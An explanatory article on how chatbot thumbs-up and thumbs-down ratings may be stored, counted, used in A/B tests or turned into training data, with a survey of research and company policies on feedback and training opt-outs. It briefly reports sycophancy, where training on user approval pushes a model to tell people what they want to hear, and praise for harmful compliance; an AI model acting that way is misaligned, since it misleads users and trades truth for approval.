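# Are chatbot ratings used to train the model, and can one application's assistant grow apart from the model beneath it?

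## How a chatbot is trained and where a rating could enter

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show small buttons beneath their replies, usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Pressing one is a rating, a deliberate reaction to that particular reply. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask for similar feedback, from general chatbots to the shopping assistants of Amazon and eBay. A thumbs-down could alter the model, help decide which of two models other people get next month, or sit unused in a database.

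In an invented example, a chain of garden centres offers an assistant on its website. The chain rents the underlying language model from a large AI company and has added its own instructions, a stock list and a chat window. A customer asks when to prune a lilac, and the assistant recommends late winter. The customer knows that pruning then would cut off the spring's flower buds, which have already formed, and presses thumbs-down.

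### The stages of training

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model uses the weights to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by repeatedly picking one according to those probabilities. Training a model means adjusting its weights.

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection. The pretrained model only continues text. Given the lilac question, it might well add three more questions, as pages from gardening forums often do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained their model InstructGPT, a forerunner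 of ChatGPT, for the second objective in two further stages.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People, or nowadays other models, write ideal answers to a range of requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and nobody supplies the answer. The training system scores the replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that when it designs the scoring for ChatGPT, it considers whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. Each score that goes into the total is a reward signal, and the company sets how much each one counts.

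Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could give by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. For InstructGPT, people ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from those rankings. The reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without new human labels.

Recent models are still trained in this order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by "post-training", the collective name for the later stages. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra likewise reports alignment work ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning.

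A company could use ratings in either of the later stages, by training the model to imitate well-rated replies or by turning the ratings into a reward signal. Ratings are of little use in pretraining, which requires text but no judgment of its quality.

### Who makes the judgements

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the feedback has mostly come from hired workers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on language models, relied on comparisons from Scale AI, a data-labelling company that the researchers briefed with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions in OpenAI's test interface, but the contractors judged which answers were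 good.

Paid judges still do much of this work. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. A smaller contract costs around $500,000, and the data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Anthropic states in its system card that workers it engages through data platforms do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

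The people who judge a model's replies influence what it learns. The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Labelers who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, so the preference was not limited to the first group, though the second group were hired labelers too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process, and that good ratings from the same workforce do not show that its judgments capture what the developers care about.

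Users and annotators each have advantages as judges. An annotator works from instructions and typically compares several answers to one question, while the garden-centre customer saw a single answer and reacted because it was wrong. But the customer knew what the question was for and knew lilacs. An annotator working through unrelated prompts might have accepted "late winter", since it is the right time for many other shrubs.

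Frik and colleagues say that user feedback costs less, is available at greater scale, carries more context and may be more representative. However, their study tested feedback forms and did not compare models trained on the two kinds of data. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give conversational agents so little useful feedback, cites earlier findings that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and short replies are noisy, sparse and skewed towards crude acceptance or rejection.

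Users normally rate answers to their own questions. Lambert mentions an unsettled question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. A contractor who grades replies to someone else's question has less reason to reward agreement than the person who asked it.

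### What can change besides the weights

Suppose the garden-centre chain takes the complaint seriously. It could correct the lilac advice in any of four places.

| What changes | How it would correct the lilac advice | Is it fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on pruning questions makes the right answer more probable | Yes |
| System prompt | The chain adds a line to the standing instructions: prune spring-flowering shrubs after they bloom | No |
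| Memory or retrieved documents | The assistant looks up a pruning guide before it answers, or keeps a note about this customer's garden | No |
| The model itself | The chain switches to another model that already gives the right date | No, although the assistant now runs on different weights |

The system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's message, and its effect can be large. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests without any change to its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one set of weights sold as two products with different safeguards. So two assistants can behave differently for as long as both are on sale, even if they run on the same model.

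A prompt is also quick to change. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb an unwanted behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

An assistant can remember a customer without further training of the model. If it recalls the customer's lilac a month later, it has typically stored a note and added it to the model's input. Other customers' conversations lack the note but use the same weights. ChatGPT's settings have separate controls for memory and for whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

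A conversation with an old model can help shape its successor even if the successor does not inherit the old model's weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. OpenAI also states there that it may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to train its models, including Astra.

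The term "base model" has two meanings. Lambert and OpenAI use it for a model that has only been pretrained. Application developers often use it for the model they started from, which has usually been through all the training stages and already behaves as an assistant. Here, "base model" means the model an application starts from, and "pretrained model" means one that only continues text. The garden-centre chain's base model is the finished assistant model it rents.

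### Five fates of one thumbs-down

Perhaps nobody ever reads the rating, and the software only stores it with the reply. Storing it does not by itself change the model. Anthropic may keep such records for up to five years, according to its help page *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google may keep staff-reviewed feedback for up to three.

Reading it may not change much either. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who work on products built with language models, mostly models they reach through another company's interface. Teams gathered evaluation data but could not turn it into improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. The same uncertainty applies to the lilac answer, since the stock list may have contained a bad care label.

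A second possibility is that the press adds one to a total. In Copilot Studio, its tool for companies that build their own assistants, Microsoft (2025) switched the thumbs on by default. An analytics page shows the assistant's maker how many thumbs up and thumbs down came in, and keeps users' written comments for 28 days. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* places these counts beside conversation outcomes and customer satisfaction. If thumbs-down jump in February, an employee may investigate, find the pruning advice and improve the assistant by adding a line to the system prompt. Google PAIR's design guide, *Feedback + Control*, describes two uses for explicit feedback. The team can look for themes and change the product, as in this example, or feed the feedback directly into the model as a signal.

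The thumbs-down can also affect which version OpenAI releases. Before a release, the company runs an A/B test in which it gives a small number of users the candidate model and compares results such as thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Suppose the customer got candidate B. If B receives six thumbs-down per thousand replies and the current version, A, receives four, OpenAI may keep A, in small part because of the lilac complaint.

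The company used the ratings only to choose between two finished versions. Both were complete before the customer typed anything, so neither was trained on those ratings, but the choice still determines which version every user gets. A company could therefore truthfully say that it never trains on ratings, even if it uses them to decide what to release each time.

Using ratings to choose between two finished versions of a model is a coarse way to steer it, because the choice carries at most one bit of information, however many thousand ratings go into it. If both versions give the wrong month for lilacs, the test can't produce the right one. But the choices add up over a series of releases, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. If ratings weighed heavily in each choice, the chosen versions would tend towards whatever earns a thumbs-up.

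A rating can also flag a conversation for human review. Google explains in *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* that clicking "Bad response" also sends the associated conversation, and that specially trained teams review feedback to identify and address problems. A reviewer at the garden-centre chain might correct the care label. A reviewer at an AI company might write a better answer, which the company could add to its examples for supervised fine-tuning. The complaint would then lead to a change in the model's weights, but the model would learn from the reviewer's answer rather than from the thumbs-down, which only flagged the conversation.

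Finally, the rating can become training data. A reward model trained on many rated replies would give low scores to replies like the lilac one, and reinforcement learning would then make such replies rarer. Some methods skip the reward model. Lambert names Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can adjust the assistant directly from single replies marked good or bad. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. In image generation, Lambert reports, companies such as Midjourney fine-tune on which of several pictures a user picked.

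Training on the rating uses more of its information than an A/B test does, because the rating stays attached to a particular question and answer. Even so, a single thumbs-down reveals little. It does not supply the right month or show whether the customer objected to the date, the length or the tone. Only a pattern across many ratings can separate those. Ratings also become less useful over time. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the replies come from the current family of models, so a complaint about last year's assistant is less useful for training this year's.

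Several of these things can happen to one thumbs-down, and companies reserve the right to do most of them at once. According to its help page, Anthropic may use feedback to analyse how well its services work, conduct research, study user behaviour and train its models. When business customers choose to share feedback, OpenAI uses it to spot patterns of use, measure quality and inform later evaluation and training. The garden-centre customer couldn't learn from either statement which of these happened to the complaint about the lilac.

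## What a chat interface records when a user reacts

The garden-centre customer pressed thumbs-down, a reaction that labels a single reply as good or bad. Other interfaces let the user choose between two replies to the same question, which gives the company a pair with one reply marked as better.

| Reaction | What the software can record | Label or pair | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Up or down for one reply, perhaps with a ticked reason and a comment | Label | A better reply to set against it |
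| Comparison after regenerating | The old reply, the new one, and "better", "worse" or "same" | Pair | Why the user wanted a new reply |
| Two replies side by side | Both replies and the choice | Pair | Whether either reply was any good |
| Emoji reaction | The emoji and the reply | Label, usually positive | Most of the replies that users disliked |
| Complaint in the next message | The message | Neither, until somebody interprets it | Users who give up without a word |

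Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down often opens a form with preset reasons and a comment box. In the Copilot assistant for its Office applications, Microsoft collects only the rating unless the user submits the form. Submitting it also sends the prompt and reply, and the user may agree to add the chat history, the files Copilot drew on and log files. In Google's Gemini, by contrast, clicking "Bad response" also sends the conversation.

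*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that in May 2023, when a user regenerated a reply, ChatGPT displayed a prompt to rate the new one as better, worse or the same. These comparisons come only from conversations in which the user had asked for another reply. By May 2024, ChatGPT was also showing some users two replies at once and prompting them to choose one. The company decides when to show these pairs, so they depend less on which users are dissatisfied, but a user can still choose one reply when both are wrong.

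Some assistants inside messaging apps allow emoji reactions, which are harder to interpret. A heart might mean "that's right", "thanks" or only "seen", and the absence of one means very little.

A typed complaint can be the most informative reaction. A user who writes "That can't be right, it flowers in May" points out the error and suggests the correction. But the software stores the complaint as an ordinary message and doesn't mark it as feedback.

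### What the buttons invite people to report

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when the product was about six months old. They found that 76.0% said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 62.9% had compared a regenerated reply with the original and 29.0% had written a comment. These figures can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users rate replies, because the researchers recruited through AI forums, social media and Prolific, a site that pays people to answer questionnaires, and screened people on Prolific with a question about submitting feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63.1% were men. Daily users were somewhat more likely to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to write comments.

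Only the 152 survey respondents who had written comments were asked about their motives. Their most common main reasons were to contribute to AI development and to say something about their own use of the tool, followed by reporting bugs and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns were the least common. People who had never given feedback most often said they didn't know they could.

Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design for much of this. Clicking is easy, and each person rates alone. Users can't revise a rating later or discuss it with other users, and only 11.2% of the commenters had heard back from OpenAI. The argument is plausible, but the survey covered only one interface, so it can't separate the effect of the buttons from what early ChatGPT users cared about.

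The eBay study by Frik and colleagues gives more direct evidence of the buttons' effect, because the researchers watched people use them. They gave 13 eBay buyers and sellers an invented problem, such as a biased or inaccurate reply, and asked them to report it with a clickable prototype. People with a merely unhelpful reply went straight to the thumbs. Some with a technical or more serious problem skipped the thumbs and looked for a "report" link or customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs were just a vote. A company that looks only at thumbs ratings would probably undercount such problems.

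Existing products make the undercount worse. The researchers inspected March 2025 screenshots of 40 products and found that eight had no feedback tool. Nearly all of the other 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. When a form listed preset reasons, they always covered topics such as accuracy, relevance and tone, but only sometimes harm or bias. The researchers then had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, grade 12 of the tools on 11 points, such as how easily a user could find the buttons. The employees had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" and understanding jargon such as "overactive refusal". Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback, and some showed the privacy notice only after the vote had been sent.

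In the prototype, the thumbs led to a form with eight preset reasons and an optional comment box. Participants mostly preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, and most liked having presets. But the labels misled them; "Unsafe," for example, made people think of physical danger. Most either doubted that they could tick several reasons or assumed they couldn't, so an unticked box is weak evidence that a problem was absent. Frik and colleagues tested whether people understood the form by paying them $50 to report an imaginary fault, so the study doesn't show how many would fill it in during ordinary use.

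### Few people rate, and not at random

Probably very few users rate any given reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. The 372 developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. Consumers may behave differently, but Meta's figure for hearts is even lower, at about 0.1% of replies.

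These rates seem inconsistent with the 2023 survey, in which over half of the people who used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The gap is partly because the survey asked about visits, while the rates count replies, and one visit can contain dozens of replies. The survey also drew keen users and relied on their memories, so the logs are the safer guide for anyone planning a feedback loop.

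The scarcity of ratings matters less than the fact that satisfaction affects who rates. A random 0.6% of a million replies would be 6,000 ratings, enough for a good estimate of average satisfaction. But Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe users who rate because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke.

Suppose the garden-centre assistant gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the customer. If 1% of the satisfied customers rate and 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, the chain receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Its dashboard shows 29% approval for an assistant that satisfied 80% of its customers. In general, if a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at the rates a and b, then

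approval = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Approval equals q only when a and b are the same or when everyone feels the same way. The chain also can't calculate q from its counts. It would have received the same 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down if only 400 answers had satisfied customers, with 2% of the satisfied and 3.3% of the dissatisfied customers rating.

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, encountered the same ambiguity. They took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the replies, treated those scores as the true quality, and simulated users who rated selectively. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections that grouped conversations by topic were still off by 22 to 33 points, but adding rough assumptions about how readily people rate reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Real users may not behave like the simulated ones.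 The researchers cite one live deployment, in which ratings implied 34% quality against an estimated 83%, but that example comes from their own earlier filing. A company could get the missing information more directly by having people grade a random sample of unrated replies.

Even a sincere rating reflects more than whether the answer was correct. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may resent a correct answer that they don't understand, or welcome a plausible one that is subtly wrong. The answer's tone and the user's mood also affect the rating, as does timing, because people usually rate advice before acting on it. A customer who knew nothing about lilacs might have given "late winter" a thumbs-up because the answer sounded friendly and confident, and not discovered the mistake until May.

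### Reading feedback out of the next message

Because so few people press the thumbs buttons, researchers also study what users type next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up prompt. They found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share that received a thumbs rating, and nearly all of these signals were negative.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues proposed estimating users' satisfaction during a conversation and asking for feedback only when it was low. Two papers from 2024 searched large collections of chatbot conversations for feedback that nobody had asked for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted follow-ups into five types, adapting all but the last from a 2023 classification by Petrak and colleagues:

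- the user repeats or rephrases the request;
- the user points out an error and says how to fix it;
- the user points out an error and leaves it there;
- the user asks for a clarification that the reply should have contained;
- the user thanks or praises the assistant.

One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with various models. After discarding non-English and offensive conversations, the researcher found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 conversations. Only nine pieces were positive. The team then had a language model search for the same five types of feedback. It flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the researcher's findings. More than half of the passages it flagged were therefore doubtful, and it missed about four in ten of the cases the researcher had found. The model produced about 174,000 examples from the whole collection.

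*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned users' complaints into 20,281 preference pairs. The complaints came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4 checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. A reply that drew a complaint became the rejected half of a pair. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new reply to fit, which became the preferred half even though no user had seen or chosen it.

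How common such feedback is depends heavily on how it is defined. Shi and colleagues found signals in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, counted any message that refined or clarified the earlier request as a retry with feedback, which covered 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat. Praise made up 1.25%.

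Typed feedback is overwhelmingly negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users rarely praise the assistant because correcting it may get them a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. The ratio of complaints to praise is therefore a poor measure of how satisfied users are.

### Whether the complaints help training

In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small pretrained models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the praise itself added little, since a pretrained model improves with almost any training on chat. When the team trained the largest of the three on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained model 75% of the time, against 78% for the version trained on praised replies.

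User feedback can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They showed each complaint to a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, had it rewrite the reply that the user had complained about, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Training on rewrites based on WildChat complaints raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, but lowered its score from 26.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. Training on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to randomly chosen prompts, without user feedback, raised the WildBench score to 28.7. One explanation the researchers suggest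 for the drop is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues, a team from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, also trained on rewritten replies, but used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original. The model's score on their test of user satisfaction rose by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 without it. The complaints accounted for only part of the improvement, since about 70% of it remained when the model rewrote its replies without seeing what the user had objected to.

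Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both labels and rewrites. Their method takes the original reply and computes the probability of each word fragment twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the input. The training signal for a fragment is

log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it).

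In one example, a user asks for YES or NO only, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES", so training discourages those words but not the "YES" itself. A message unrelated to the reply should barely change the probabilities. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

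The tests may partly explain the modest results. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had models revise 1,000 real replies with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model did so in 53% and 26%. The researchers then selected cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. The judge chose the fixed reply 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Much of the earlier work relied on AI judges or reward models, so it may have undervalued the feedback.

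That is a serious objection to the pessimistic results, but it doesn't overturn them. Another AI judge decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations it agreed poorly with a human check (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested the revision of single replies, so it is still unknown whether a model trained on those revisions would answer the next user better.

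Many complaints shouldn't change the answers other users get. In the same study, a model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but training on it would make other people who ask for pasta more likely to get vegan recipes. The lilac correction holds for anyone who grows lilacs, but "I only have a balcony" describes one customer and belongs in that customer's saved notes.

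## How to find out whether a company trains on ratings

A company would have good reason to train on the complaint about the lilac, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it does. The company's terms set out what it is allowed to do, but it may have reserved a right that it never uses.

The weakest evidence that a company trains on ratings is that its terms allow it to. A statement from the company that it does so is stronger. The strongest evidence is a paper or technical report that describes ratings as a training signal and explains how they are used.

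A statement that a company "may" train on ratings is weak evidence that it does, because reserving the right is easy and its lawyers will want to cover whatever the engineers might do in the next few years. A promise not to train on ratings is more informative, especially in a contract with a business customer, who can sue if the company breaks it. But such a promise covers only the accounts and models it names.

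### Checking the policies

Someone who wants to check a particular assistant could go about it like this:

1. Identify the product, the type of account and the country. Microsoft has several assistants called Copilot, and a rating has different consequences in each.
2. Find the rule on feedback. Companies often state it separately from their general rule on training, and it may contain an exception to that rule.
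3. Look at the verb. "May", "can", "will" and "uses" make different claims.
4. Find out how much of the conversation goes with the rating, how long the company keeps it, and whether an administrator can remove the button.
5. Note the date and save a copy, because these rules change.
6. Look for evidence of practice in technical reports, system cards, research papers and journalism.

The verbs matter most, because they distinguish what a company does from what it permits itself to do. OpenAI states in an undated help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. This describes OpenAI's practice with conversations. When people who have opted out rate a response, OpenAI writes only that it "may" train on the conversation, which gives it permission but doesn't establish that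 it does so. Anthropic also uses "may" for training on feedback.

In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, published on 16 August 2024, Microsoft announced that it would soon begin training on data from its consumer Copilot. As an example, it wrote that its models "can learn from an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections". This described a plan, and the word "can" doesn't confirm that Microsoft went on to train on ratings. In its current, undated privacy FAQ, Microsoft states that it does train on Copilot conversations, but its list of the data involved doesn't mention thumbs up or thumbs down selections.

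GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, made a firmer commitment. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (25 March 2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual users of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, unless they opted out. It lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the data it "may collect and leverage".

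In the August 2026 answers that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google states in the present tense that it uses feedback to improve and develop its products and "machine-learning technologies". That phrase could cover the Gemini model or just a filter for dangerous requests, and Google's one example is about detecting unsafe requests and responses.

The European privacy addendum of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is more specific and lists "Feedback Data" among the data that xAI processes to train and improve its models. European law requires companies to tell people why they process personal data, so this entry is better evidence than the word "may" alone, though it doesn't explain how the training works.

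The table below compares the main products. The entry for personal ChatGPT accounts is based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The entry for the API Playground, where developers try out OpenAI's models, is based on OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

| Product and date of the policy | May the company train on a rating? | Does a rating override an opt-out? | What goes with the rating | How long the company keeps it |
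|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal (OpenAI, undated) | Yes | Yes | The entire conversation | No period given |
| API Playground (OpenAI, undated) | Yes, if the organisation's owner has enabled the button | No, the owner must opt in first | The conversation up to that point, including uploaded files | No period given |
| Claude, personal (Anthropic, undated) | Yes | Yes | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years |
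| Claude, commercial (Anthropic, undated) | Yes | Yes, it lifts the default ban on training | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini, personal (Google, August 2026) | Yes | Yes | With activity saving off, the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years |
| Gemini in Workspace (Google, May 2026) | Not for the models behind Workspace | No | The prompt and reply, if the user ticks a box | Up to 18 months |
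| Copilot, personal (Microsoft, undated; plan of August 2024) | Yes | No such exception listed | Not specified | Conversations for 18 months by default |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft, undated) | Not for its "foundation" models | No | The prompt and reply once the user submits the form; more with consent | No period given |
| GitHub Copilot, personal (GitHub, from April 2026) | Yes | No | Not specified, but GitHub also trains on prompts, replies and nearby code | No period given |
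| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise (GitHub, from April 2026) | No | No | Not specified | No period given |

### When a rating overrides the training setting

Personal ChatGPT accounts share conversations for training by default, but users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". Even then, if a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, if someone describes a medical problem, then asks in the same chat how long to boil an egg and gives that answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the medical details too.

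Google can collect more. Gemini has a setting called Keep Activity, which saves chats and lets Google train on them. If a user has switched it off and then sends feedback, Google collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploads and content from connected apps. So if a user complains in the evening about pruning advice, Google could also collect a chat from that morning about a family quarrel. Deleting the activity afterwards doesn't delete chats that service providers have already reviewed.

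Anthropic sets narrower limits on what it includes with a rating. It stores the entire related conversation, but leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. It also says it doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

Anthropic's exception for feedback predates its current training policy. An earlier version of its terms ruled out training on users' non-public material except in two cases, one of which was feedback. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that from 25 September 2025 the company could train on conversations unless users disabled a setting, whereas previously they had to enable it. The company could still train on content that users reported through feedback, even if they opted out. Anthropic's consumer terms of 5 May 2026, which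 ConductAtlas quotes in *Claude.ai Terms of Service* (2026), are broader still, because someone who rates a reply agrees that Anthropic may use the feedback "however we choose".

GitHub's opt-out covers ratings too, because GitHub counts them as interaction data and doesn't train on the interaction data of anyone who has opted out. Microsoft's consumer Copilot seems to work the same way, since Microsoft says it doesn't train on data from people who have opted out and lists no exception for ratings. Microsoft also excludes users in several countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam, so the rules for a rating may depend on the user's country.

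A company can collect ratings without training on them, so a reader could easily overstate a clause that mentions only collection. In a version of its policy dated 11 November and since replaced, xAI (2024) wrote that it might collect thumbs ratings even from users who had opted out of training. That sentence did not mention training on those ratings.

A company can defend an override by arguing that pressing the button is a deliberate act and that a complaint is hard to investigate without the surrounding conversation. This is reasonable if people know what they are sending, but often they probably don't. Most of the feedback tools that Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback.

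Ratings are the most common exception to a training opt-out, but a company may still train on some conversations from people who have opted out and never rate anything. OpenAI may train on personal users' sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives selected people access for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if they have opted out. Anthropic may train models for its safeguards team on conversations that its safety systems have flagged.

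### What business customers can rule out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that by default they don't train on what business customers type or on the replies, but they treat ratings differently.

By default, Anthropic does not train on conversations from commercial accounts, but if a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it. An owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by turning off the "Rate chats" setting. A law firm that bought Claude because of the no-training default would want to know about this setting, since any employee can otherwise make a conversation available for training by rating a response.

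OpenAI's Playground, by contrast, shows no feedback button until the organisation's owner enables it, and then shows only a thumbs-down. Any ratings OpenAI collects this way will therefore be negative, with no positive ones to compare them with.

Owners can also choose to share all their organisation's prompts and replies from OpenAI's programming interface. Some get free use of the models in return, up to a million word fragments a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. If the garden-centre chain accepted this offer, its customers' questions could help train OpenAI's models even if no customer rated a reply. The chain would have to confirm that it had permission to share the questions.

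OpenAI's two help pages for ChatGPT Business and Enterprise state that the company doesn't train on customer data by default, but they give no separate rule for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A customer who needs to know whether ratings are used for training should get the answer from OpenAI in writing.

Google makes the clearest distinction between account types in Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), which answers questions about documents that the user uploads. When a consumer clicks thumbs up or down, Google collects the prompts, sources, uploads and outputs, has staff review them, and may use them to improve its models. When a Workspace or school user does so, Google promises that nobody will review their uploads, questions or answers and that it won't train on them. The buttons look the same in both cases, so users need to know their account type to tell which rule applies.

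Google has a similar rule for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and the other Workspace applications. It doesn't use ratings there to train the generative models that support Workspace, but it does use them to track satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features.

Microsoft's promise for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for its office software, is also limited. In documentation that uses an older name for the product, Microsoft states that it doesn't use feedback to train the "foundation LLMs" (large general-purpose language models) behind the assistant, but may use it to improve the product. The statement doesn't mention smaller models, such as one that decides which of a company's files to show to the assistant. It also doesn't rule out using feedback to adjust the system prompt or choose between versions.

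Microsoft says an employer's IT administrator can turn this feedback off, delete it, see who sent it and read most of the attached content. So an employee who dislikes an assistant their employer has just bought may hesitate to press thumbs-down.

Contracts can also set different rules for a conversation and the feedback about it. Anthropic's terms for schools bar it from training on customer content, but another clause allows it to use feedback about its services. Anyone signing such a contract should check which clause covers a conversation that a teacher submits with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

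These defaults limit what an AI company can learn from the users of any one application, but they don't answer every question a buyer might have. A buyer could ask a supplier:

- Does any model learn from our users' ratings, including reward models, safety filters and search tools?
- Do the ratings help you decide which version of a model to release, even if you don't train on them?
- What do you receive along with a rating, and when do you delete it?
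- Can we remove the button?

### Evidence that ratings have reached training

People often claim that the rating buttons do nothing. In *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, somebody asks how a simple yes or no could help train a model. Another person replies that the buttons aren't directly used for training and exist to make customers feel good, but offers no evidence and admits having "no idea" how OpenAI uses the thumbs in practice.

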